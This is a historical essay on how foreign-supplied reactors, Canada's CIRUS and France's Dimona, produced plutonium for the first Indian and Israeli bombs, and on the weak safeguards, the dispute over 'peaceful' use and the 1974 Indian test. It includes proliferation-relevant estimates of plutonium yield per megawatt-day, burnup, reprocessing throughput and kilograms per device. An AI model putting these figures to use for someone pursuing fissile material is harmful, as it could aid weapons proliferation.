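# Foreign-supplied reactors and plutonium for the first Indian and Israeli bombs

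## How a reactor produces plutonium for a bomb, and which parts can be bought

In the 1950s India and Israel each acquired a foreign reactor that later produced the plutonium for their first bombs. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS reactor, and in 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. France supplied Israel with a reactor and a plutonium separation plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and most outside analysts think Israel had its first weapons by 1967. India is still making plutonium for weapons, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts.

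India and Israel were followers, states trying to reach a capability that others already had. A follower that cannot buy a piece of equipment may still manage to build it later, so the effect of a purchase is best measured in years saved. Much the same question now applies to the advanced AI chips that countries trying to catch up in AI buy from abroad. Estimating how many years a foreign reactor saved has to start with how much plutonium a bomb program needs and how much one reactor can make in a year.

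### From uranium to plutonium

A nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in practice either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022), the difficulty of producing them "remains the main technical barrier" to getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, a foreign reactor helps a weapons program with its hardest technical problem.

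Mined uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can, as Kütt, Mian and Podvig explain in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2022*. One route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about one per cent, so separating them is slow and, with the methods of the 1950s, required enormous plants.

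The other route uses the uranium-238. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits inside a reactor, it releases heat and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the others and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel. A production reactor is one that its owner runs mainly to make plutonium, whatever its official label.

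Fission releases neutrons at around a tenth of the speed of light, and they need slowing before they are likely to split more uranium-235. The material that slows them, the moderator, must not absorb too many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Heavy Water Reactors* (2017) lists only three practical moderators for unenriched fuel: heavy water, graphite and beryllium. Heavy water is water in which the hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope twice as heavy as the usual kind.

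A state that could not enrich uranium therefore had two realistic choices, graphite or heavy water, and both were hard to obtain. Graphite has to be extremely pure, because traces of boron absorb neutrons. German physicists measured impure graphite in 1940, concluded that graphite would not work, and based their wartime program on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Heavy water did not have this purity problem, but it was scarce. Four wartime plants in the United States and Canada had made 81,470 pounds of it, about 37 tonnes, by the end of 1945. Part of that stock went into NRX, a Canadian research reactor that started up in 1947 and was then the most powerful of its kind in the world.

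In return, natural uranium offers independence. An owner who uses enriched fuel has to keep buying it from one of the few countries that can make it, whereas natural uranium can come from the owner's own mines. The heavy water stays in the reactor and needs only topping up. Dimona's director, Manes Pratt, told visiting American inspectors in 1961 that Israel had chosen natural uranium out of a wish "to produce as much as possible within their own borders" (quoted in Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021, *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*).

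### Why the fuel comes out early

The longer plutonium-239 stays in the reactor, the more likely it is to absorb another neutron, which either splits it or turns it into plutonium-240. Further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. Weapon designers want as little of these heavier isotopes as possible, mainly because plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously. Weapon-grade plutonium is more than about 90 per cent plutonium-239, while plutonium from ordinary used power-station fuel is only 50 to 60 per cent.

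Burnup, the energy drawn from each tonne of fuel, measures how long the fuel has worked. It is given in megawatt-days (MWd) per tonne, where one MWd is one megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Low burnup gives weapon-grade plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials regards power-station plutonium as usable in weapons too, as did the US Department of Energy in 1997, but a state making its first device has good reason to prefer the cleaner, weapon-grade material.

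Making clean plutonium for a bomb uses more fuel. In their model of Dimona's early years, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin put the burnup at about 400 MWd per tonne. Each fuel load stays in for three months, and the operators then need about a month to unload, refuel and restart. On that schedule, a reactor of around 40 megawatts uses about 27 tonnes of uranium a year. It could have produced the same heat from 11 tonnes if the operators had left the fuel in until it reached 1,000 MWd per tonne. A power company would always leave the fuel in longer, because fresh fuel costs money and the company has no use for clean plutonium. Frequent refuelling at low burnup is therefore one of the better outward signs of a reactor's purpose.

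The used fuel then goes to reprocessing, which chemically separates the plutonium from everything else in it. At the burnup in the Dimona model, each kilogram of uranium contains 0.39 grams of plutonium, so a plant has to process more than two and a half tonnes of fuel to recover one kilogram. The fuel is so radioactive that it must be handled by remote control behind heavy shielding. The program then has to turn the plutonium into metal and the metal into the core of a device. Much of the design work can be done before any plutonium is available.

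### How much a reactor makes in a year

The arithmetic is short:

*plutonium per year (grams) = thermal power (MW) × full-power days × grams of plutonium per MWd*

Thermal power is the heat the reactor produces. Full-power days are the year's operation converted to days at full power, so two days at half power count as one.

A reactor's heat output is a good guide to its plutonium production because it reflects the number of fissions. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, splitting one kilogram of fissile material releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of high explosive, so one megawatt-day takes the fission of a little over a gram. After some neutrons sustain the chain reaction and the reactor's structure absorbs others, each fission leaves roughly one to convert uranium-238 into plutonium. This should produce about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, and the detailed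 simulation of Dimona's original fuel by Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin gives 0.98 grams.

For a reactor of 40 MW that manages 270 full-power days, the sum is 40 × 270 × 0.98 = 10,584 grams, or about 10.6 kilograms a year. (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin get 10.3 kilograms because they assume 39 MW.)

The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that a first-generation bomb needs 5 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained 6. At those amounts, the 40 MW reactor makes enough for about two bombs a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a more cautious figure of 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in production. At 8 kilograms per bomb, the reactor makes enough for one a year, with some left over.

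If the same reactor runs for half as many days, its yearly output drops to 5.3 kilograms, which is enough for one device if everything goes well and for none by the agency's measure. New operators of an unfamiliar reactor could easily lose that many days to faults and fuel shortages. The table shows how long it takes in each case to accumulate the material for a first device. Its last row applies the same formula to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, assuming the top of its estimated range of 20 to 25 MW and operation at 70 per cent of capacity.

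| Reactor | Full-power days a year | Plutonium a year | Time to make 6 kg | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 270 | 10.6 kg | 7 months | 9 months |
| 40 MW | 135 | 5.3 kg | 14 months | 18 months |
| 25 MW (Yongbyon) | 256 | 6.3 kg | 11 to 12 months | 15 months |

The Yongbyon row is a rough check on the method. That reactor uses graphite where Dimona uses heavy water, but the result is close to the "up to 6 kg" a year that the panel reports for Yongbyon. The times in the table cover only making plutonium inside the fuel. Cooling the used fuel, reprocessing it and producing metal take additional time.

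The last of the three numbers in the formula varies least, from 0.86 to 1.04 across the three fuel designs that Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin simulated for Dimona. The amount of plutonium therefore depends mostly on the reactor's power and operating days, and an outsider who knows both can estimate it fairly well. A supplier largely settles the power when it agrees to a design, though owners can sometimes raise it afterwards. The operating days depend on the people who run the plant.

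### What a supplier can provide

*A Plutonium Primer* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2004) lists what a country needs to make plutonium on its own from natural uranium: uranium deposits, a mine, a mill to concentrate the ore, a plant to purify the concentrate, another to turn it into fuel elements, a plant for heavy water or reactor-grade graphite, a reactor, and a reprocessing plant. In a country without nuclear power, most of these facilities have few other customers.

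A foreign supplier can provide nearly all of this. It can supply a proven reactor design, which saves the buyer years of calculations and work on test reactors. French engineers did the design calculations for Dimona. The supplier can also build the reactor, or send specialists and components that the buyer's own firms lack. It can deliver heavy water and the first loads of fuel, so that the reactor can start before the buyer has plants to produce either. It can also sell a reprocessing plant and train the staff. Training attracts less attention than construction, but trained staff can later build another plant without help.

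Unlike most strategic imports, a reactor is equipment that makes the scarce input rather than the input itself. A country that managed to buy 6 kilograms of plutonium would have enough for one device. With a 40 MW reactor and a way to reprocess its fuel, it would have enough for one or two more every year, as long as it could find uranium and keep the plant running.

Published knowledge was a poor substitute for this kind of help. The United States and France declassified detailed information on reprocessing in the 1950s, but Cirincione and Wolfsthal still call it a complex engineering procedure. They write that almost every state that has tried the plutonium route has sought outside help, including India, Iraq, Israel and Pakistan. The exception is North Korea, which apparently built its reprocessing plant without foreign aid. This pattern suggests that help was worth having, but it doesn't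 show how much longer the work would have taken without it, because a government with a willing seller will usually take the offer even if it could have done the job alone.

The supplier usually leaves the device itself to the buyer, including its physics, its explosives and the shaping of the metal. The buyer also decides whether to build one. A government can run a 40 MW reactor for years, store the used fuel in a pond and never make a weapon, or it can keep the choice open while the plutonium accumulates.

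### Controls before 1957

Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. David Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute, recalled that in November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science only if there were enforceable safeguards against its destructive use. Ten years later the sharing was well under way, but there was still no international inspectorate, so the only controls on a reactor were those its seller had asked for.

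American terms were the most detailed. From 1955 the United States signed cooperation agreements that carried safeguards, with 42 countries by the end of 1959. Israel was among the earliest. Under the *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), in the United Nations Treaty Series, the United States would lease Israel enriched fuel for research reactors, normally no more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at a time. Israel guaranteed that nothing it received would go to weapons or any other military purpose. It had to return the used fuel unaltered, admit American observers on request, and report each year on the reactor's power levels and fuel burnup, from which one can calculate plutonium production. But these duties covered only what Israel obtained under the agreement, so they did not apply to a reactor from another country. The agreement's definition of a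 research reactor also left out any reactor "designed primarily for the production of special nuclear materials", a legal category that includes plutonium.

The Soviet Union set fewer formal requirements. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA, it did not require inspections, only a pledge to use the aid for peaceful purposes and the return of used fuel. Returning the fuel was a much more effective safeguard than the pledge, because it left the buyer with nothing to reprocess. A pledge alone would have left the plutonium in the buyer's hands.

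No rule required other suppliers to ask for even that much, and the statute then under negotiation would not require it either. Secrecy was also not much of a barrier by this time. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, France published the closely guarded technology of reprocessing.

American officials saw the danger. While preparing for the 1956 conference on the statute, they doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. Fischer calls some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant "astronomically high". John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should stop promoting peaceful nuclear technology abroad. He concluded that it should not, on the argument that withdrawal would not prevent the spread of weapons and would leave the field to suppliers who worried less about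 diversion.

The strength of that argument depends on how many such suppliers there were. The statute's negotiators counted five countries as the most advanced in atomic technology: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. So few countries could conceivably have agreed on a common set of export conditions, but they had not. The IAEA's board approved its first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, in January 1959 and its first general system in 1961. By then Canada and France had made their deals with India and Israel.

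## Canada's CIRUS reactor and the conditions attached to it

India's first production reactor, at Trombay near Bombay, was supplied as foreign aid and was officially called a research reactor. In September 1955, after more than a year of talks, Canada agreed to build India a 40 MW copy of NRX, the Canadian heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. Escott Reid, the Canadian high commissioner, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, signed the formal agreement in New Delhi in April 1956.

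The Canadian money came through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for South and Southeast Asia. According to a summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay to design and manufacture the reactor and to supervise its installation. It would also train Indian staff and send experts to help with initial operation. India would provide the site and local labour and materials. The whole project cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR, 1996), a group critical of the nuclear industry. India paid the rest and expected to own the reactor outright. According to the script of a newsreel about the signing, Learning on Screen's *Canada/India Atom Plant*, India would have "complete control" once the reactor was working, which was expected to take two years but took four.

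### Why Canada offered it and India wanted it

Canada had worked on the wartime atomic project but chose not to build its own weapons. It hoped to export heavy-water power reactors of the type it later sold as CANDU. According to the Canadian Book Review Annual's review of *The Politics of CANDU Exports*, Canada saw developing countries as its main customers and tied reactor sales to aid. A working reactor at Trombay, run by people who had trained at Chalk River, was presumably a good advertisement. In 1963 India agreed to buy a much larger Canadian power reactor for a site in Rajasthan.

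Canadian officials set weak conditions on the Indian reactor despite knowing that reactors like NRX made useful plutonium. They knew this because Canada sold some. CCNR's *Canadian Plutonium Sold* reproduces an American statement that about 252 kilograms of plutonium went from Canada to the Savannah River plant in South Carolina in used fuel. The Americans blended it into material for their own weapons.

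Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy program, wanted the reactor. India was already building a small reactor, Apsara, with British help and British enriched fuel, but its power was only 1 MW. The Canadian design was forty times as powerful and ran on natural uranium, which India could mine. Bhabha also had a civilian use for plutonium. India has a lot of thorium but little uranium, and he planned eventually to use plutonium as the starting fuel for reactors that would turn thorium into more fuel.

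Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), a detailed history on a specialist website, goes further and treats the purchase as a deliberate step towards a weapons option. Its best evidence comes from Kenneth Nichols, an American engineer who was selling power stations for Westinghouse in 1960. He later recalled that Nehru asked Bhabha in front of him that year whether he could make an atomic bomb. Bhabha thought he could, in about a year, and Nehru told him not to do it until he gave the word. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Nehru's public remarks in 1948, when he said that he wanted atomic energy for peaceful purposes but that no "pious sentiments" would stop India from using it otherwise if compelled. The evidence supports a wish to keep the choice open, but not a plan to build a bomb. A large natural-uranium reactor suited Bhabha's power program and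 a weapons option equally well, so the purchase alone doesn't show which he had in mind.

### Heavy water from America, fuel from two countries

The reactor needed about 19 tonnes of heavy water, roughly half of what the United States and Canada had produced during the entire war. India could not make it in 1956. The United States agreed that February to sell it, and the reactor's name became CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, U.S. (Some accounts give the amount as 21 tons and others as 18.9 tonnes, but these are nearly the same quantity in American and metric units.)

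The fuel was harder to settle. Under the 1956 agreement, either Canada or India could supply the fuel elements, the metal-clad uranium rods in the core, and the two governments would decide which before the reactor was ready. India set up its own fuel program under the metallurgist Brahm Prakash. Whoever made the fuel would have the stronger claim to the plutonium produced in it, and a supplier could also ask for the used fuel back, as the Soviet Union did with its customers.

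CIRUS was to use both Canadian and Indian fuel, so Nuclear Weapon Archive's history is not quite right to say that India refused Canadian fuel altogether in order to keep complete control of the plutonium. In April 1960 Harry Williamson, of the Canadian embassy in Washington, let American officials read, but not keep a copy of, a confidential letter that the Canadian high commissioner had sent to Nehru on 6 February. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and the reactor would also use Indian elements. A blog post, *India diverted fuel from a Canadian research reactor* (2019), gives the Canadian share of the first load as half, which is consistent with the letter if the core held around 200 elements.

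The rest of the letter dealt with the plutonium:

- India would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
- The Indian Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year.
- If Canada asked for a joint audit, India would agree to one, and the two sides would write the report together.
- The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian elements.

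The drafters saw a problem with the last point. Indian and Canadian fuel elements would be in the same core, and nobody could tell afterwards which plutonium had come from which. They therefore allowed India to set aside an amount of plutonium equal to what the Canadian elements had produced and offer it to Canada at a fair price. India was not obliged to do so, and Canada had first refusal only on plutonium that India did not want to keep.

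The refuelling rate suggests a larger gap. American analysts reported in 1964 that India was changing the whole core every six months. At that rate, Canada's 100 elements would have run out after about the first load. Unless Canada sent more, all later fuel was Indian, and the auditors would have had nothing new to count. Only India's general promise of 1956 to use the reactor for peaceful purposes would still have applied to the plutonium from that fuel.

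The American who read the letter told Williamson he thought it meant Canada had no safeguards at all. Speaking off the record, Williamson did not disagree. He said that Lorne Gray, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that designed the reactor, had negotiated the terms with Bhabha before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about them. The ministry could then do little but insist on a formal exchange between governments. Bhabha had wanted to keep the arrangement secret even from his own government.

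Three days later Williamson gave a fuller defence. He said Canada had made the original agreement in 1956, before anyone put much stress on safeguards, and could hardly add them afterwards. This excuse is only partly good, since the United States had been writing inspection rights into its own agreements from 1955. His other reason is more convincing. He said that if Canada had held out, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation, so they wanted Canadian advisers and fuel there when it started.

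This put Canada in a poor bargaining position, because it had already spent its money and its name was on the reactor. It would have been better placed to ask for inspection before construction began.

CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction on 10 July 1960. Canada's worry about Indian fuel had some basis, because India had trouble at first making uranium metal of the required purity. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that traces of neutron-absorbing impurities can stop a reactor from working properly. The reactor ran erratically for its first three years and reached its full 40 MW only in October 1963. By then, though, India could make the fuel itself and had lost its main reason to accept conditions from a fuel supplier.

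### What Canadian inspectors were allowed to see

Canada had some access to the CIRUS reactor but very few rights over it. American officials correctly concluded in 1964 that Canada had no right to inspect it, but Canadian inspectors were at the reactor in June 1968 and left alarmed.

The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote the 1964 assessment. As the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported when the papers became public, the bureau found that Canada had set no specific safeguards when it supplied the reactor. It also noted the fuel changes every six months, which were quick for ordinary research but about right for producing weapon-grade plutonium.

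A rough calculation shows why. India designed its Trombay reprocessing plant to match CIRUS's output, about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. At two cores a year, each core would hold about 10 tonnes. If the reactor ran at 40 MW every day for six months, the burnup would be 40 × 183 ÷ 10, or about 730 MWd per tonne. At two-thirds of that running time, it would be a little under 500, not far above the figure for Dimona's early fuel. Analysts in Washington could draw this conclusion without visiting the reactor if they knew how often the fuel came out.

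By 1968 Canada had inspectors in India for another project, the Rajasthan power station, which it was helping to build under stricter terms. *GOI Nuclear Program* (Weathersby, 1968), an airgram from the American embassy in New Delhi signed on 28 June, describes a visit to the site the week before by a team from Canada's national regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board. The team was generally satisfied, apart from the delays. The airgram does not mention CIRUS. The same Canadian diplomat, Eric Wang, had also spoken to the Americans in confidence. A week later, in *Indian Nuclear Program* (1968), the State Department instructed the embassy in Ottawa to ask the Canadians about the Rajasthan inspection without mentioning the other conversations with Wang.

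The confidential part was probably about Trombay. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), which drew on declassified American telegrams, Canadian experts told US diplomats that some CIRUS fuel had left the reactor at a burnup low enough to yield weapon-grade plutonium. They thought India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. By the formula in the previous section, that would take about 306 days at full power, or 84 per cent of the year. The estimate was an upper limit for a well-run reactor and did not measure how much India had made.

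The most likely explanation is that the team saw CIRUS on the same trip, either under the joint-audit clause or because its hosts let it in. The American embassy in Ottawa reported in a June 1974 cable to the State Department that officials of the control board had repeatedly visited every Canadian-assisted nuclear site in India as inspectors. The 1960 letter let Canada seek a joint audit of its own fuel elements, but it did not give Canada the right to send its own people to check all the fuel whenever it chose, which is what the Americans meant by inspection.

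The inspectors also could probably have done little with their findings. According to American and archival summaries, neither the 1956 agreement nor the letter set a minimum burnup. Taking fuel out early was expensive and suspicious, but India had not promised to leave it in. Even a full audit might have missed enough plutonium for one device. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, reports that in 1972 the control board thought India could easily divert that much and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

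### The dispute over "peaceful"

The remaining constraints were India's separate promises to Canada about the reactor and about Canadian fuel, and its promise to the United States about the heavy water. The American contract, dated 16 March 1960, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". None of these texts defined "peaceful".

This gap was real in the 1960s, when engineers in several countries hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or to release underground gas. The United States had a government program, Project Plowshare, to develop the idea. In the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, India argued that a non-nuclear state had as much right to such explosions as anyone else. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bars its non-nuclear members from acquiring any nuclear explosive. The United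 States offered instead to carry out peaceful explosions for other countries as a commercial service. According to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, Indian diplomats called this "atomic apartheid", and India did not sign the treaty.

The United States answered on technical grounds that a device able to dig a harbour could also destroy a city, and that no inspector could tell a peaceful explosive from a weapon. Developing a peaceful explosive was therefore "tantamount" to developing a weapon, as the State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that September. On this reading, using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would break the heavy-water contract.

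Both sides had a case. The American argument about the physics is right, and India's later conduct supports it. In a 2006 report covered by Dawn, the analyst Joseph Cirincione wrote that India by then admitted the 1974 device was a test of a weapon design, and he concluded that India had cheated on its commitment to Canada. But whether India broke that commitment in 1974 depends on what "peaceful" meant when India made it, and by the time of the heavy-water contract in 1960 the United States itself used the word to cover some explosions. A supplier can't make a new definition binding ten years later by announcing it. Two years before the test, the State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156* still proposed seeking wider international acceptance of the American reading, and noted that India had questioned it.

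India had at least taken advantage of a vagueness that it fully understood. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Bhabha said that India could make a bomb within eighteen months. The Australian diplomat Plimsoll remarked in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* that this seemed to ignore the peaceful-use condition on the plant from Canada.

### Warnings without penalties

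In 1970 both suppliers told India how they interpreted its promises. American officials had seen signs that India might be preparing a peaceful nuclear explosion. They worried about their own position as much as India's, because if they kept quiet and India then used plutonium made with American help, it could fault them for never having objected. The State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), a telegram of 31 October, therefore told the embassy to make the American view clear. The formal note followed on 16 November and named CIRUS. India did not change its position, replying that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

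Canada had a more direct sign of trouble when, at about the same time, India stopped sharing its statistics on plutonium production. Canadian officials described this to the American embassy in March 1972 as a "blackout", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents. It led Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, and then other officials, to warn India directly not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. In Washington, the issue never rose much above the State Department.

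Canadian officials disagreed about how soon India could have a device ready. Gray returned from a visit to India convinced that there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran the Atomic Energy Commission. He thought a device would take three or four years to prepare. Officials at the control board estimated from India's plutonium production that it would take no more than a year. An American science attaché who heard both views was closer to the truth in suspecting that Sethna had misled Gray.

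The warnings did not work, and some of the diplomats involved had not expected them to. In January 1972 the American embassy in New Delhi believed that neither the United States nor anyone else could influence Indian nuclear policy. The embassy in Ottawa thought that outside pressure would make a test more likely. The American government had not decided what it would do if India went ahead. In March 1972 a State Department official told the Canadians that any punishment would depend on whether a test violated existing agreements, which was still in dispute.

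### The cut-off, and whose heavy water it was

India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974. Trudeau called it a betrayal. Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation with India and later offered to resume it under tougher safeguards, but India refused, and cooperation ended for good in 1976. A Canadian minister gave the same account many years later when he defended the policy in Parliament (openparliament.ca). Individual shipments had stopped before the 1976 break. Indira Gandhi told the Indian parliament in February 1975 that Canada had cancelled an export permit for nuclear equipment (Press, *Permit cancelled*, 1975).

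Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told reporters that the plutonium had come "from a Canadian reactor", not from an American reactor under American safeguards, according to Artistes pour la paix's *Canada’s plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024). But when he met the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, in June 1974, he privately admitted that the American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy" too, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference'* (1974).

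American officials then had to decide whether their heavy water had helped to make the plutonium. They could avoid responsibility by supposing that it was no longer in the reactor when the plutonium was made. In *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, a former legislative aide recalled an official assuring him that the United States had "nothing to do with it" and that this was a Canadian problem. He wrote that it took him two years to find out that the United States had supplied the heavy water. Yet the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, an August 1974 memorandum, called the sale "widely known" and complained that the Canadians kept mentioning it in public.

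American heavy water almost certainly helped to make the plutonium in the device. The claim that this water had gone is weak, because a reactor loses heavy water only slowly, through leaks and evaporation. If CIRUS had lost a tenth of its stock every year, a high rate, and India had replaced all of it with water from elsewhere, about 23 per cent of the original, or more than 4 tonnes, would have remained after fourteen years. After seven years, when some of the plutonium for the device may already have existed, 48 per cent would have remained. To remove all of it, India would have had to drain and refill the reactor. That was possible, since India had been making some heavy water since 1962, but it would have been a strange thing to do with a scarce and expensive material.

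The commission's staff wanted to raise the matter with India. They argued that the United States had warned against precisely this use in 1970, and that other countries would notice if it let the matter drop. But they advised waiting, because the United States was seeking new assurances about Tarapur, a power station it had supplied, and did not want CIRUS to complicate the talks.

### A common rule for suppliers

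Canada also concluded that stricter terms from one seller were not enough. A British telegram, *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), records that Canada had already sought support from other suppliers when India was looking for its first power stations. Canadian diplomats told the French government that Canada would require adequate safeguards on any stations Canadian firms sold, and urged every other supplier to do the same. Without such an agreement, a buyer who disliked one country's conditions could try another country. After 1974, for example, the Soviet Union supplied much of what Canada had stopped sending, although only under safeguards.

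The Indian test made the other suppliers more willing to listen. From 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan met privately in London to agree on common export conditions, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to a British record, *Pages 18-21 from FCO 66751* (2023), Canada would join only if France did and wanted more countries included, and its official complained that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had behaved irresponsibly over India. The U.S. Embassy in London reported that the Canadians proposed sanctions during the talks against buyers who broke their agreements, especially by setting off a nuclear explosion.

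The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978, and several of them addressed problems that CIRUS had exposed. A buyer now had to promise explicitly not to use what it bought for any nuclear explosive device, so it could no longer argue that a peaceful explosion was allowed. It also had to give international inspectors access to the supplied items. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. The guidelines were not a treaty, and until 1992 they did not require a buyer to put all its nuclear plants under inspection, so a country could still buy one reactor under safeguards and run another without them.

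Canada and the United States had more success with other countries. They threatened to withhold nuclear technology from governments that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within about two years of the Indian test. These countries still needed foreign suppliers, so the threat had some force.

Losing foreign help had no effect on CIRUS, because India already had the building, trained operators, its own uranium and its own fuel plant. The reactor's design was finished and India had few foreign parts left to buy, so CIRUS was much less exposed than a half-built power station. The loss did hurt the power program, which suffered long delays and cost overruns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts this, but points out that it conflicts with the national belief that Indian nuclear work was always self-reliant. By its account, India depended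 on foreign assistance from Apsara and CIRUS onwards, including for the design of its main type of power reactor.

CIRUS went on making plutonium after Canada ended its cooperation in 1976. India also used it as the model for Dhruva, a larger reactor at the same site. In 2001 Nuclear Weapon Archive attributed nearly half of the weapon-grade plutonium then in India's stockpile to CIRUS. India closed the reactor for a long refurbishment in 1997 and later restarted it. It shut CIRUS down permanently on 31 December 2010, as it had committed to do as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States.

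## From CIRUS fuel to India's 1974 test

Canada's aid did not include a plant to separate the plutonium from CIRUS's used fuel. India built one beside the reactor at Trombay under the name Project Phoenix. Nehru approved it in July 1958, two years before CIRUS started up. Construction began in 1961, and the first used fuel went in during 1964. The plant cost about $7.5 million, less than half the price of the reactor. India tested a device ten years later. For about the first five of those years, it probably did not have enough separated plutonium to make one.

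### An Indian plant with an American design

Indian officials present the plant as home-made. According to the Department of Atomic Energy's *The Tricolours of Nuclear India* (2005), the formal order came on 31 December 1958, and the job went to a team of young engineers and scientists who knew the subject only from coursework at the atomic energy training school. They had little guidance beyond some conference papers from Brussels, so they designed the plant "literally from first principles" between 1959 and 1961. Indian industry had no experience of such demanding specifications, so the team made the equipment itself. The plant began treating radioactive fuel in August 1964.

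Other histories of the program credit the design to the Vitro Corporation of America, an engineering firm that the department's account of the plant does not mention. The department prizes self-reliance, so it had a reason to leave out a foreign contractor. Its account says the team ran experiments during the design years to "confirm the design data", which suggests that the team may already have had data from an outside firm. The plant used PUREX, a reprocessing method that the United States had developed for its weapons program and then published.

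The evidence for other foreign suppliers is thinner. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *India's Stocks of Civil and Military Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, think India probably bought many goods abroad for its two production reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva. The same organisation probably bought some abroad for Phoenix too, but this is inferred from the reactors, not from a record of purchases.

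Most likely, Vitro drew up the basic design, and Indians did the detailed engineering, made and installed the equipment and ran the plant. If so, "indigenous" accurately describes the plant's construction but not its design. In either case, no foreign government had a right to inspect the plant.

The plant could process about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, roughly what CIRUS was due to discharge. The Indian physicist Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, gives 0.9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of fuel at a burnup of 1,000 MWd per tonne, so 20 tonnes would contain at most 18 kilograms, and about half that at a burnup of 500 MWd per tonne. Some writers mistakenly give the plant's capacity as 20 tonnes of plutonium a year, which is about a thousand times as much and would be enough for more than 3,000 bombs. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini estimate that all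 of India's reactors together had made only about 660 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the end of 2014.

The department and Rajaraman both give the plant's nominal capacity as 30 tonnes of fuel a year. At that rate, it could have treated all the spent fuel from CIRUS with a third of its capacity to spare.

### What American analysts concluded in 1964

The State Department's intelligence bureau began to worry about the plant a few months before it opened. In February 1964 its deputy director, George Denney, told the secretary of state in *Possible Indian Nuclear Weapons Development* that India would soon be able to make weapon-grade plutonium free of safeguards. Indian uranium had by then replaced the Canadian fuel in CIRUS. Denney thought the reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year and that India could build a crude device within one to three years of the plant's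 start-up. He also noted that India had already paid the high capital cost of producing the material for a weapon.

Part of this forecast depended on a generous estimate of the plant's capacity. Denney believed it could process a whole reactor core, about 10 tonnes, in about a month, which was four times the nominal rate.

The bureau's director followed with a longer memorandum on 14 May. Thomas Hughes, in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, started from the six-month fuel changes at CIRUS and allowed that the Indians might have an innocent reason for them, such as training. Then he asked what the new plant was for, and could not find a civilian answer:

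- India would have no power reactors burning plutonium before the end of the decade at the earliest.
- Scientists who wanted small amounts for research could buy them cheaply abroad.
- The first Indian power station, Tarapur, would use American fuel, which the United States would probably reprocess itself.
- No other country without nuclear weapons had a separation plant of its own, except perhaps China. (A group of European countries shared one in Belgium.)

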